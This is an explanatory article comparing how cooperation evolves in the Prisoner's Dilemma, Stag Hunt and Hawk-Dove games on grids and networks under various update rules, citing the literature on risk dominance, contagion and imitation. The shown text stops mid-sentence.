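# Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove in space: which games reach full cooperation, and why

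## The three games and how players on a grid change their choices

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its simplest models have two players, two choices each, and four possible payoffs for each player. Three of these models, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Hawk-Dove game, are standard tools for studying cooperation in biology, economics and philosophy. Evolutionary game theory, which the biologist John Maynard Smith and others developed from the 1970s, applies such games to whole populations. Individuals who earn more leave more offspring or attract more imitators, so the share of the population making each choice changes over time.

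In the textbook version of these games, any player can meet any other. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the players on a grid instead, where each met only its neighbours, and cooperators survived in a Prisoner's Dilemma that would have driven them extinct in a freely mixing population. Other researchers later put the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove on grids. Of the three games, the Stag Hunt reaches full cooperation (everyone or nearly everyone cooperating) over the widest range of payoffs and of rules by which players change their choices. The payoffs explain part of this, even without a grid.

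### Four payoffs and three stories

In each game a player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Two cooperators earn R (the "reward") each, and two defectors earn P (the "punishment") each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns S (the "sucker's payoff") and the defector earns T (the "temptation"). The names come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the letters apply to any game in which both players have the same two options and the same payoffs. The ranking of the four payoffs determines which game it is.

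In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms. A suspect who confesses and incriminates a silent partner gets a large cut in the sentence. If both confess, each gets a small cut. If both stay silent, the police have only enough evidence for short sentences. Cooperating here means cooperating with the other suspect by staying silent. *Evolutionary game theory*, a review by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), sets the payoffs at T = 5 for confessing while the partner is silent, R = 3 each if both are silent, P = 1 each if both confess, and S = 0 for staying silent while the partner confesses. Confessing gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does, 5 against 3 if the partner is silent and 1 against 0 if the partner confesses. So both confess and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by staying silent.

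The Stag Hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two people can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his lecture *The Stag Hunt* (2001), the philosopher Brian Skyrms gives a shared stag the value 4, a hare the value 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a stag hunt without a partner the value 0. Hunting stag is C and hunting hare is D. Each hunter does best by matching the partner: if the partner hunts stag, stag is worth 4 and hare 3, and if the partner hunts hare, stag is worth 0 and hare 3. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get somewhere only if both row, while a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

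Maynard Smith and George Price devised Hawk-Dove to describe fights between animals over a resource. A "hawk" escalates and a "dove" backs down, so dove is C and hawk is D. Two doves share, a hawk takes everything from a dove, and two hawks injure each other, which is the worst result. The game is also called Chicken or Snowdrift. In Snowdrift, two people are trapped at either end of a blocked road. Each would prefer that the other did the shovelling, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. With the values in the review by Roca and colleagues (T = 5, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0), a player always does best by doing the opposite of the other player. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 rather than 3, and cooperating against a defector earns 1 rather than 0.

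### The payoff plane

Four numbers are more than the comparison needs. Which choice pays more does not change if one subtracts the same amount from every payoff, or divides every payoff by the same positive number. So one can subtract P from all four and divide by R − P, as long as mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection. R becomes 1, P becomes 0, and two numbers remain:

T (scaled) = (T − P) / (R − P)

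S (scaled) = (S − P) / (R − P)

After scaling, the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become T = 2 and S = −0.5. The snowdrift payoffs become T = 1.67 and S = 0.33, and Skyrms's Stag Hunt payoffs become T = 0 and S = −3. From here on, T and S are the scaled values.

Every game is now a point on a plane, with T on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical. To the right of the line T = 1, a player earns more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one, so players face a temptation to exploit. Below the line S = 0, a cooperator who meets a defector earns less than if both had defected, so players face a fear of being exploited. Players face both in the Prisoner's Dilemma (lower right), only the fear in the Stag Hunt (lower left), and only the temptation in Hawk-Dove (upper right). They face neither in the upper left, which game theorists call the Harmony game because cooperating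 is the better choice there whatever the other player does.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, let T run from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, which gives each class a unit square. Most of the literature keeps to this range by convention, but the classes extend beyond it. Skyrms's hunters, for example, still play a Stag Hunt at S = −3. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, puts S on the horizontal axis and covers values from −5 to 5. Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, uses T − 1 and S, so that the four classes meet at zero. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) sorts games by the signs of T − R and P − S, which gives the same two dividing lines.

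Four different payoffs can be ranked in 24 ways, which gives 12 distinct games because the labels C and D are interchangeable. Most have no common name. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) lists one that does, Deadlock, with the ranking T > P > R > S. Each player does better by defecting, and both do better when both defect than when both cooperate, so nobody faces a dilemma. Researchers can leave aside the eight or so games outside the four squares because the squares already contain every pattern of equilibria that a symmetric two-choice game can have. Roca and colleagues count six games in which one choice is always better, three that reward doing the same as the other player, and three that reward doing the opposite. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony represent the first group, the Stag Hunt the second, and Hawk-Dove the third.

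Some studies cover only a line through the plane. Nowak and May varied T and held S at 0, on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove. Perc and Szolnoki (2009), in *Coevolutionary games*, call this the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. Another common line is the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Then R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0, and after scaling, S + T = 1. For Hawk-Dove the usual line is S + T = 2. Animal fights fall on this line if two doves split the prize evenly. If r is the value of the prize divided by the cost of an injury, scaling gives T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r.

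A change in circumstances can also move a game from one square to another. Skyrms starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, which lies at the far corner of its square (T = 2, S = −1). He then lets the same two players meet again after each round with probability 0.6. Each player chooses one of two plans for the whole series, either always defecting or playing "Trigger", which cooperates at first and retaliates against a defector. Over the series, two Trigger players earn 7.5 each and two constant defectors earn 5 each. When the two plans meet, Trigger earns 4 and the defector 7. After scaling, T = 0.8 and S = −0.4, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Any probability of meeting again above one half has this effect. Repetition removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator but not the fear of being exploited, so the players still have to trust each other.

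### When everyone can meet everyone

The reference point for all work on grids is the well-mixed population, in which each player is equally likely to meet any other. Suppose a share x of it cooperates. A cooperator then earns x + (1 − x)S on average, and a defector earns xT, since defectors get nothing from each other. The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed in 1978, lets the share of cooperators grow in proportion to the difference between the two:

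dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [cooperators' average − defectors' average]

cooperators' average − defectors' average = S − x(S + T − 1)

The derivation assumes an infinite population that meets at random, with no mutation and with growth linear in the payoff difference.

The payoff difference is a straight line in x, so its values at the two ends determine the rest. It equals S when almost nobody cooperates (x = 0) and 1 − T when almost everybody does (x = 1). The fear of exploitation (S) therefore determines how a few cooperators fare among defectors, and the temptation to defect (T) determines how a few defectors fare among cooperators.

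In a well-mixed population, cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma earn less than defectors whatever their share, so they die out. In Harmony they always earn more, so they take over. In Hawk-Dove they earn more when rare and less when common, so the population settles at a mix of cooperators and defectors. In the Stag Hunt they earn less when rare and more when common, so the population ends up all cooperators or all defectors, depending on the starting share.

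The crossing point is where S − x(S + T − 1) = 0, that is

x = S / (S + T − 1).

At this mixed share, both choices give the same payoff. In Hawk-Dove, the population returns to this share after a disturbance. In the Stag Hunt, the share is a tipping point equal to (−S) / [(−S) + (1 − T)], which is the loss from cooperating with a defector divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from defecting on a cooperator. The greater the first loss, or fear, the more cooperators it takes before cooperation grows by itself.

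In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Full cooperation is an equilibrium only when T is below 1, which among these three games is true only of the Stag Hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma or Hawk-Dove, a single defector in a population of cooperators earns T in every meeting while the others earn about 1, so defection spreads. In a Stag Hunt, the same defector earns less than its neighbours, and defection dies out. Anything that keeps a Prisoner's Dilemma or Hawk-Dove population at full cooperation must therefore continually counteract the incentive to defect, whereas in a Stag Hunt it only has to get the population past the tipping point.

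If half of a well-mixed population cooperates at the start, half of the Stag Hunt square ends in full cooperation, namely the games whose mixed equilibrium has fewer than half the players cooperating. This portion falls to a quarter of the square if one third cooperate at the start, and rises to three quarters if two thirds do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove squares, no part reaches full cooperation unless everyone cooperates from the start, although the final share of cooperators averages one half across the Hawk-Dove square.

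In half of the Hawk-Dove square, S + T is above 2, so a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators. The population as a whole then does best with some defectors, which is another reason not to expect everyone to cooperate. S + T is never above 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt.

Three games with definite numbers make the comparison easier to follow on a grid, where the arithmetic gets longer.

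| Sample game | T | S | Cooperators' average minus defectors' | Well-mixed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.6 | −0.6 | x − 0.6 | all C from a start above 0.6, all D from below |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | all D |
| Hawk-Dove | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.8x | half C, half D |

The Stag Hunt is one that Roca and colleagues simulated in 2008. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a donation game with a benefit 3.5 times the cost, so cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.4 however many others cooperate. Its S + T is 1, so the formula for the mixed share would divide by zero, and the game has no mixed share. In the Hawk-Dove game S + T is 1.8, which is less than 2, so full cooperation would be best for everybody. Players would average 1 if all cooperated, compared with 0.7 at the half-and-half resting point.

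### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

A Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which everybody does the same thing, and the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave two ways of ranking them. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that pays everybody more. In a Stag Hunt this is always full cooperation, at 1 against 0. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose choice is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either thing. Against such an opponent cooperating earns (1 + S)/2 on average and defecting earns T/2. So C is risk-dominant exactly when 1 + S is greater than T, or

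T − S < 1.

On the plane, this is the diagonal of the Stag Hunt square from lower left to upper right, and the games above it favour C. The mixed share is one half along the same line, because a choice that does better against an opponent equally likely to play C or D also does better in a population split evenly between the two.

In Skyrms's Stag Hunt, hunting stag is payoff-dominant but hunting hare is risk-dominant. A hunter with no idea what the partner will do expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so hunts hare. In the sample Stag Hunt, where T − S = 1.2, cooperation is also payoff-dominant and defection risk-dominant, but by a smaller margin: a player with no idea what the other will do expects 0.2 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting. Some authors use "risk-dominant" more loosely. In their review, Roca and colleagues give an example Stag Hunt with R = 6, S = 1, T = 5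 and P = 2, and call defection risk-dominant because it is the better choice when the other player defects. By Harsanyi and Selten's measure, neither choice is risk-dominant in that game, since 6 + 1 = 5 + 2.

When T − S is below 1, cooperators earn more on average than defectors in a population split evenly between the two. When T − S is above 1, defectors earn more, so if an evenly split population still reaches full cooperation, the cause must be something other than average payoffs, such as who meets whom.

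### Grids, neighbours and clustering

A lattice is a regular grid with one player on each site. Each player meets only its k nearest neighbours, and k is the degree of the lattice. On a square lattice the usual choices are k = 4 (north, east, south, west) and k = 8, which adds the diagonals, so that a player's neighbours are the squares a chess king could reach. Simulations usually join opposite edges so that nobody sits on a border. A player plays the game with every neighbour and adds up the results. With n cooperators among its k neighbours,

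a cooperator scores n + (k − n)S, and a defector scores nT.

Local density takes the place of the population average here, and this can change the well-mixed outcomes above.

Lattices also differ in clustering, the chance that two neighbours of a player are themselves neighbours. It is zero on the 4-neighbour lattice, 2/5 on the triangular lattice, where each player has six neighbours, and 3/7, or about 0.43, on the 8-neighbour lattice. According to *Cooperation in regular lattices* (2022), two linked players on the 8-neighbour lattice share either four neighbours or two, depending on the direction of the link. They share four if the link runs along a row or column and two if it is diagonal. Adding over a player's eight links gives 4 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 24, which counts each linked pair of neighbours twice, so 12 of the 28 possible pairs are linked, and 12/28 = 3/7.

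Roca and colleagues compare each lattice with a random network to find out whether an effect comes from clustering or just from having few partners. Each player in the random network also has k neighbours, but they are chosen at random, so there is almost no clustering.

### Five rules for changing one's choice

An update rule specifies how and when players change their choices in response to the payoffs, and a grid can give quite different results under different rules. Under synchronous updating, all players revise at once, as in a species whose generations do not overlap, while under asynchronous updating they revise one at a time in random order.

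This example shows how the rules differ in determining whether a defector switches. In the sample Stag Hunt on a 4-neighbour lattice, cooperators fill everything to the left of a straight vertical line and defectors fill everything to the right. A defector right beside the line has one cooperating neighbour and scores 0.6. That neighbour has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so it scores 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The defector's other three neighbours are also defectors. The two along the line score 0.6 each, and the one behind scores 0.

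Under **copy-the-best**, a player adopts the choice of whichever neighbour, itself included, scored most, and keeps its own choice in a tie. Nowak and May used this rule, which Hauert calls "best takes over" and Roca and colleagues call "unconditional imitation". It is deterministic. The defector copies the neighbouring cooperator that scored 2.4, and every other defector along the line also becomes a cooperator, so under synchronous updating the line moves one column to the right in a single step.

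**Proportional imitation.** A player picks one neighbour at random. If that neighbour scored more, the player copies it with probability

(neighbour's score − own score) / Φ,

and otherwise does nothing. When everyone has k neighbours, Φ equals k × [max(1, T) − min(0, S)], which is large enough to keep the probability from exceeding 1. In the sample game Φ is 4 × 1.6 = 6.4. The defector picks the cooperator one time in four and then copies it with probability 1.8/6.4, or 0.28, so it switches in about 7 per cent of its revisions. In a large well-mixed population this rule reproduces the replicator equation, and for that reason Roca and colleagues treat it as the proper test of what a grid adds.

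**The Fermi rule.** A player again picks a neighbour at random, but copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β × (neighbour's score − own score)]).

Szabó and Tőke proposed the Fermi rule in 1998 in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. It is named after a function of the same shape in physics. The number β sets how strongly scores affect copying; Perc and Szolnoki use a noise level K = 1/β instead. At β = 1, the defector copies the cooperator in 86 per cent of the revisions in which it picks that neighbour, or 21 per cent of all its revisions. With β close to zero, the first figure is about 50 per cent whatever the scores. Unlike under proportional imitation, a player can also copy a neighbour who did worse. At β = 1, the cooperator at the line switches to defection in 3 to 4 per cent of its revisions.

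**Death–birth updating.** *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* defines it as follows: one player, chosen at random, dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness. One can also read it as a person who decides to think again and picks a model among the neighbours, successful ones more often. Fitness is usually

1 − w + w × score,

where w is the strength of selection. Many mathematical results hold only for weak selection, meaning w close to zero, where the game changes the chance of being copied only slightly. At w = 0 a cooperator takes the defector's place with probability 1/4, simply because one neighbour in four cooperates. At w = 0.1 the probability is 0.29.

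Under this rule the player's own score has no influence. In their review, Roca and colleagues use "death–birth" for a different rule, in which the player competes with its neighbours and may keep its choice. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* calls this second rule the imitation process and distinguishes it from death–birth. The two rules give different thresholds for cooperation.

T and S do not quite fully describe the game under the Fermi rule and death–birth updating. Under the Fermi rule, doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling β. Under death–birth updating, adding a constant to every payoff makes fitness differences relatively smaller, as lowering w does. Results for these rules therefore need to be reported with their β or w. Neither change to the payoffs affects the outcome under copy-the-best, proportional imitation or best reply, provided every player has the same number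 of neighbours.

**Best reply.** A player picks the choice that would have given it the highest payoff against its neighbours' last choices, regardless of how well those neighbours did. With the sample payoffs, this means comparing the share of cooperating neighbours, n/k, with the mixed share. In the Stag Hunt, a player cooperates if more than 0.6 of its neighbours do, which means at least three of four neighbours, or five of eight. In Hawk-Dove, it cooperates if fewer than half of them do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it never cooperates. Unlike the copying rules, best reply can bring back a choice that no one in the neighbourhood is making.

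The defector beside the line has one cooperating neighbour out of four. It earned 0.6 by defecting and would have earned 1 + 3 × (−0.6) = −0.8 by cooperating, so it keeps defecting, even though the cooperator next to it earns four times as much. That cooperator has three cooperating neighbours out of four and keeps cooperating, so the line does not move.

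## Mathematical results for players who choose the best reply to their neighbours

Economists who study these games mostly assume that players choose the best reply, which makes two of the three games easy to analyse. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player defects the first time it revises its strategy and never switches back, whether or not the players are on a grid and however many cooperate at the start.

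In Hawk-Dove, a player does best by differing from its neighbours. On the 4-neighbour lattice, every player in a chessboard of cooperators and defectors is therefore making its best reply, since all four of its neighbours play the opposite strategy. Players who start with random strategies form patches of this pattern, with irregular boundaries where the patches don't line up, and never settle on full cooperation.

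A player's number of cooperating neighbours is a whole number, so a small change in T or S often changes nobody's choice, and the level of cooperation in Hawk-Dove changes in steps as T or S varies. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) simulated best reply over the whole payoff plane in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* and found these steps on every kind of network they tried. Average cooperation over the Hawk-Dove square stayed at its value in a well-mixed population.

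In the Stag Hunt, full cooperation and full defection are both resting states on any network, and there may be mixed ones as well. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025) finds that games that reward matching typically have fewer resting states than games that reward differing, take longer to reach one and are more robust, although they have more resting states on networks with little clustering. Which resting state a Stag Hunt population reaches, and how soon, is an open question.

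### Rare mistakes in a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed Stag Hunt, the starting share of cooperators determines which uniform state the population reaches, and best reply then keeps it there. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, removed this dependence by adding mistakes. In every period, each player has a small probability ε of making the choice that is not the best reply. Occasionally enough players err together to push the population past the tipping point, so over a very long time it visits both uniform states. A state is stochastically stable if the fraction of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as ε does.

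*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) analyses 101 players who each interact with all the others, in a game with the same tipping point as the sample Stag Hunt. Starting from full cooperation, 40 players must defect by mistake at the same time before defecting is as good a reply as cooperating. Starting from full defection, 60 must cooperate by mistake. These events have probabilities of the order of ε⁴⁰ and ε⁶⁰, and the second becomes negligible beside the first as ε, the chance of a mistake, shrinks. In the long run, the population therefore defects nearly all the time. The same argument works for any Stag Hunt in a large population, because mistakes by fewer than half the players are enough for the risk-dominant choice to take over.

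The long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive. If players err once in a hundred choices, 40 mistakes coincide in about one period in 10⁵², and every additional player makes the wait longer. Kandori, Mailath and Rob gave the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Many people consider its layout inefficient, but it has so many users that individuals switching independently will not displace it in any reasonable time.

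James Bergin and Barton Lipman raised a different objection, that the result depends on how likely each kind of player is to make a mistake. Suppose contented cooperators err with probability ε² and discontented defectors with probability ε. The 40 mistakes needed to end full cooperation are then as unlikely as 80 mistakes with probability ε each. Ending full defection still takes only 60 of those, so cooperation is the stochastically stable state.

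Recent work varies the players' attitudes to risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) again reduces the problem to comparing how hard it is to escape from each uniform state. According to *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026), differences in risk attitude between players can alone leave a population split between the two choices, even though everyone has the same payoffs and prefers the same outcome. The paper also works out when this split is stochastically stable.

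### Ellison's ring

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, kept the rare mistakes but changed who plays whom. In the simplest version, the players stand in a circle and each plays only its two neighbours. Suppose they play the sample Stag Hunt and everyone cooperates until two adjacent players defect by mistake.

1. Each of the two now has one defecting and one cooperating neighbour. Cooperating is the better reply only if more than 0.6 of a player's neighbours cooperate, and here half do, so both keep defecting.
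2. The players on either side of the pair also have one defecting and one cooperating neighbour. They switch to defection when they revise.
3. The next players along are now in the same position. If everyone revises in each period, the run of defectors grows by two players per period, and in a ring of 101 it reaches everyone after 50 periods.

Two adjacent cooperators in a ring of defectors go back to defecting, because only half of each one's neighbours cooperate. If any two adjacent defectors remain after a round of mistakes, defection spreads to the whole ring again. To escape from full defection, the mistakes must therefore leave no two defectors side by side, which takes at least 51 mistakes among 101 players.

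At an error rate of one in a hundred, two particular neighbours err together once in 10,000 periods on average. The ring has 101 pairs of neighbours, so a starting pair appears about once in a hundred periods, whereas the 40 mistakes needed in the well-mixed population coincide about once in 10⁵² periods. Doubling the number of players makes a starting pair twice as likely on the ring, but in the well-mixed population it raises the number of mistakes that must coincide from 40 to 80. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in large well-mixed populations, while evolutionary forces may determine the outcome among players with few neighbours.

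Even a single mistake can be enough to start the spread of the risk-dominant choice. If players revise one at a time in random order, one of the mistaken player's two neighbours is twice as likely to revise first as the player itself, and once a neighbour has switched, neither of the pair has reason to switch back. With more neighbours on each side, the starting group has to be larger, but its size does not depend on the length of the ring. Bergin and Lipman's objection also fails if the ring is long enough, because however the error rates differ, the number of mistakes needed to escape from the risk-dominant choice grows with the ring, while the number needed to reach it does not.

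Which choice spreads depends only on risk dominance, meaning which choice is the better reply when half the neighbours cooperate. With T = 0.2 and S = −0.6, T − S is 0.8, which is below 1, so cooperating is risk-dominant and two adjacent cooperators convert a ring of defectors. Local interaction speeds up agreement throughout the Stag Hunt square, but players agree on cooperation only in the half where T − S is below 1.

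### Fronts on a square lattice

Two adopters of the risk-dominant choice are often too few to spread it across a square lattice. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asked when a choice can spread from a finite group to an infinite population if players always choose their best reply. Each network has a contagion threshold, and the choice spreads from some finite group if and only if the share of neighbours who must make it before a player adopts it is below that threshold.

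On a square lattice, the threshold for cooperation follows from a straight front between cooperators and defectors. A defector beside the front has one cooperator among its four neighbours, or three among eight if diagonal neighbours count. It switches to cooperation if this share exceeds the mixed share, so cooperators advance only if the mixed share is below 1/4 with four neighbours or 3/8 with eight.

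A group of cooperators whose edges are not straight can grow for a while. On the 4-neighbour lattice, a defector in a notch or beside a slanting edge has two cooperating neighbours, so it switches to cooperation whenever the mixed share is below one half. This growth stops once the group fills the rectangle that encloses it, because each defector outside then has at most one cooperating neighbour.

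In the sample Stag Hunt the mixed share is 0.6. On the 8-neighbour lattice, a defector beside a straight front has 3/8 of its neighbours cooperating, too few for it to switch. A cooperator beside the front has 5/8, or 0.625, just enough for it to stay. The front therefore does not move. The line in the earlier 4-neighbour example stays put for the same reason.

Roca and colleagues show that on the 8-neighbour lattice cooperators advance across a straight front if S > 3(T − 1)/5, defectors advance if S < 5(T − 1)/3, and the front is frozen in between. Cooperators therefore advance in 30 per cent of the Stag Hunt square, defectors advance in another 30 per cent, and straight fronts are frozen in the remaining 40 per cent. With four neighbours, cooperators and defectors each advance in one sixth of the square, and straight fronts are frozen in the other two thirds.

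Wider neighbourhoods shrink the frozen region. If each player meets all 24 neighbours within two steps in any direction, Morris's threshold rises to 5/12, and it approaches one half as the neighbourhood grows. Morris also proved that no network has a threshold above one half. So if defection is risk-dominant and players choose best replies without mistakes, cooperation cannot spread from a small group through a large population on any network.

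A front with a step in it moves even in games where a straight front freezes. On the 8-neighbour lattice, the cooperator at the corner of the step and the defector in its angle each have four cooperators among their eight neighbours. One of them always has a reason to switch, so the step travels along the front and the whole front shifts by one row, in favour of the risk-dominant choice. A single mistake can make such a step. If one cooperator on the sample game's frozen front defects by mistake, the cooperators beside it along the front have only four cooperating neighbours, and they defect too if they revise before the mistaken player switches back.

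Roca and colleagues observed these fronts on a lattice of 100 × 100 players with eight neighbours each, in the game with T = 0.2 and S = −0.6. One third of the players cooperated at the start. In a well-mixed population everyone would have ended up defecting, because cooperation spreads there only if more than 43% of players cooperate at the start. On the lattice the isolated cooperators disappeared first, but some dense clusters survived and grew from the sides that had a step, until cooperation filled the lattice. In other runs the clusters ended up with straight or diagonal sides and stopped growing. The share of runs that ended this way became negligible on larger lattices.

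Across the Stag Hunt square, when one third of players started as cooperators, the lattices reached full cooperation in about twice as many games as a well-mixed population. When two thirds started as cooperators, the lattices produced less cooperation than a well-mixed population. On the lattices, both starts led to nearly the same result as a half-and-half start, in which the risk-dominant choice wins. A lattice therefore helps an initial minority of cooperators if cooperation is risk-dominant, and harms an initial majority if it is not.

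Rare mistakes let the risk-dominant choice spread across the whole lattice, as they do on the ring. Ellison (2000) showed that on the 4-neighbour lattice, two mistakes at diagonally adjacent sites are enough to start the spread. The two players who neighbour both sites then see half their neighbours making the risk-dominant choice and follow, which gives a stable block of four. After that, a single mistake beside the block adds a row. For the sample Stag Hunt, the numbers of mistakes compare as follows.

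| Who meets whom | From all C to all D | From all D to all C |
|---|---|---|
| 101 players, all with all | 40 at once | 60 at once |
| 101 players on a ring, two neighbours each | 2 side by side | at least 51 |
| 100 players on a 10 × 10 lattice, four neighbours each | 2 at once, then single ones | at least 10 |

Networks made of tight groups more easily get stuck with some groups cooperating and others defecting. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) simulated a Stag Hunt with a tipping point of two thirds on a network of 20 players in groups of five, with few links between the groups. Under plain best reply, this mixed outcome was common. When players made occasional errors, every run ended in full defection.

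The order in which players revise can also affect which choice takes over on a small network. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) gives an example of a starting pattern from which either choice can spread to everyone. In that example, each choice takes over if the players who gain by switching to it all move before anyone switches the other way.

### Noisy best reply as a magnet

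So far every mistake has been equally likely, however much it costs. Lawrence Blume used the logit rule instead, under which costly mistakes are rarer. A player cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β × (payoff from C − payoff from D)]),

where both payoffs are against the neighbours' current choices. The formula has the same shape as the Fermi rule, but here a player compares its own two options.

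Assign a value of 1 − T to each link between two cooperators, −S to each link between two defectors, and zero to each mixed link. Suppose that a defector with n cooperating neighbours switches to cooperation. The total over all links then changes by

n(1 − T) + (k − n)S,

which is exactly what the player itself gains. A player who looks only to its own payoff therefore tends to raise the total as well, and over a long time each pattern of choices appears with a probability proportional to exp(β × total).

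The same formula describes the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which atoms point up or down, neighbouring atoms tend to align, and an outside field favours one direction. In the Stag Hunt, the advantage of matching one's neighbours corresponds to the atoms' tendency to align, and 1 + S − T corresponds to the field. The field is positive when cooperation is risk-dominant and negative when defection is.

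In the sample Stag Hunt, a link between cooperators has the value 0.4 and a link between defectors 0.6. A lattice of 100 players with four neighbours each has 200 links, so the total is 80 under full cooperation and 120 under full defection. At β = 1, full defection is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, times as likely as full cooperation. Both totals depend only on the number of links, so rearranging the links would not change this ratio, but adding more would increase it. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) proves, for certain networks in which all players have the same number of neighbours, that the probability that everyone makes the risk-dominant choice rises with that number at any finite β.

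A lattice of cooperators can remain cooperative for a long time before it switches to defection, much as a magnet can point against a weak field before it flips. In the sample game with four neighbours, a square block of L × L defectors among cooperators changes the total by 0.4L² − 2L. The total falls until the block is two or three players wide, so small blocks usually shrink. Beyond that size, each completed row raises the total and the block tends to grow. This critical size does not depend on the number of players in the lattice, whereas in a well-mixed population the number of defectors needed to switch everyone to defection rises in proportion to the population.

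The risk-dominant choice can also spread without persistent noise. In *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, Blume (1993) removed the noise and let players revise one at a time in random order. On the 4-neighbour lattice, if players adopt the risk-dominant choice as soon as one neighbour has it, two adjacent adopters always convert everyone, and a single adopter does so with probability 4/5. If players need two adopting neighbours, a finite group cannot spread past its straight sides, as Morris's threshold implies. But a random start usually supplies stray adopters beyond those sides, and a player between a stray adopter and the group has two adopting neighbours. Morris reads a result by In Ho Lee and Ákos Valentinyi as suggesting that the risk-dominant choice always spreads when adopters are scattered at random over a large lattice.

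### When players copy the best-paid neighbour

A player who copies the neighbour with the highest payoff, unlike one who chooses the best reply, can learn from someone in better surroundings. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Simon Weidenholzer studied this copying rule on Ellison's ring, with players making rare mistakes, and found that the payoff-dominant choice can prevail.

Suppose each player on the ring has two neighbours on each side, and four adjacent cooperators stand among defectors in the sample Stag Hunt. The two in the middle each have three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so they each score 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. The defector next to the group has two cooperating neighbours and scores 1.2. It can see one of the middle cooperators, two places away, and copies it. The group grows at both ends until everyone cooperates, although defection is risk-dominant. On a ring of 101, four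 mistakes are therefore enough to reach full cooperation, while escaping from full cooperation takes at least 26, because fewer would leave four adjacent cooperators somewhere, and that group would grow back.

With only one neighbour on each side, defection still wins in the long run, because the defector at the edge of a group of cooperators scores 0.6 and sees only the cooperator at the edge, who scores 0.4. According to Weidenholzer, the payoff-dominant choice wins in every coordination game if the neighbourhoods are large enough and the ring is long enough. Players who can see slightly beyond the people they play with do not need wide neighbourhoods. If each plays with one neighbour on each side but also sees the scores of the players two places away, three adjacent cooperators are enough for cooperation to spread, because the defectors at the edge can see the middle cooperator, who scores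 2.

On a lattice, copy-the-best moves the straight fronts that best reply leaves frozen. In *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions Under Local Interactions and Imitation*, Ille also finds that payoff dominance plays the major role on a lattice when players interact with and observe the same small set of neighbours.

Copying does not overcome every failure to coordinate, though. *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures* (Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, 2010) studies minimum-effort games, in which the lowest effort in a group limits what the whole group achieves. If players see only the people they play with, the inefficient outcome arises on every network. If they also see other players, the efficient outcome eventually prevails on any network that meets a minimal condition.

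## Mathematical results for players who copy successful neighbours

The number of possible patterns on a network grows exponentially with the population, so when copying involves chance, exact calculations for selection of any strength are feasible only on special networks, such as a star, in which one central player is linked to all the others (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026, *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*). Most mathematical results therefore assume weak selection, which makes the game a small correction to random copying, a well-understood process.

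The outcome depends on the copying rule. If each player has four neighbours and the population starts evenly split between cooperators and defectors, death–birth updating leads to full cooperation in nearly all Stag Hunts, including most of those in which defection is risk-dominant. Pairwise comparison (the Fermi rule) does so only if cooperation is risk-dominant.

### Why neighbours become alike

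Suppose first that payoffs have no effect and players copy random neighbours. Each player copied their choice from a neighbour, who copied it from one of their own neighbours, and so on. If the choices of two adjacent players trace back to the same earlier player, the two players have made the same choice.

Take a very large network without short loops, in which everyone has k neighbours. Each step back in time shortens the distance between the two sources with probability 1/k and lengthens it with probability (k − 1)/k. A random walk of this kind that starts at distance one reaches zero with probability 1/(k − 1). If it never does, the two choices have unrelated origins, and the neighbour cooperates with probability x, the share of cooperators in the population. The expected share of cooperators is therefore

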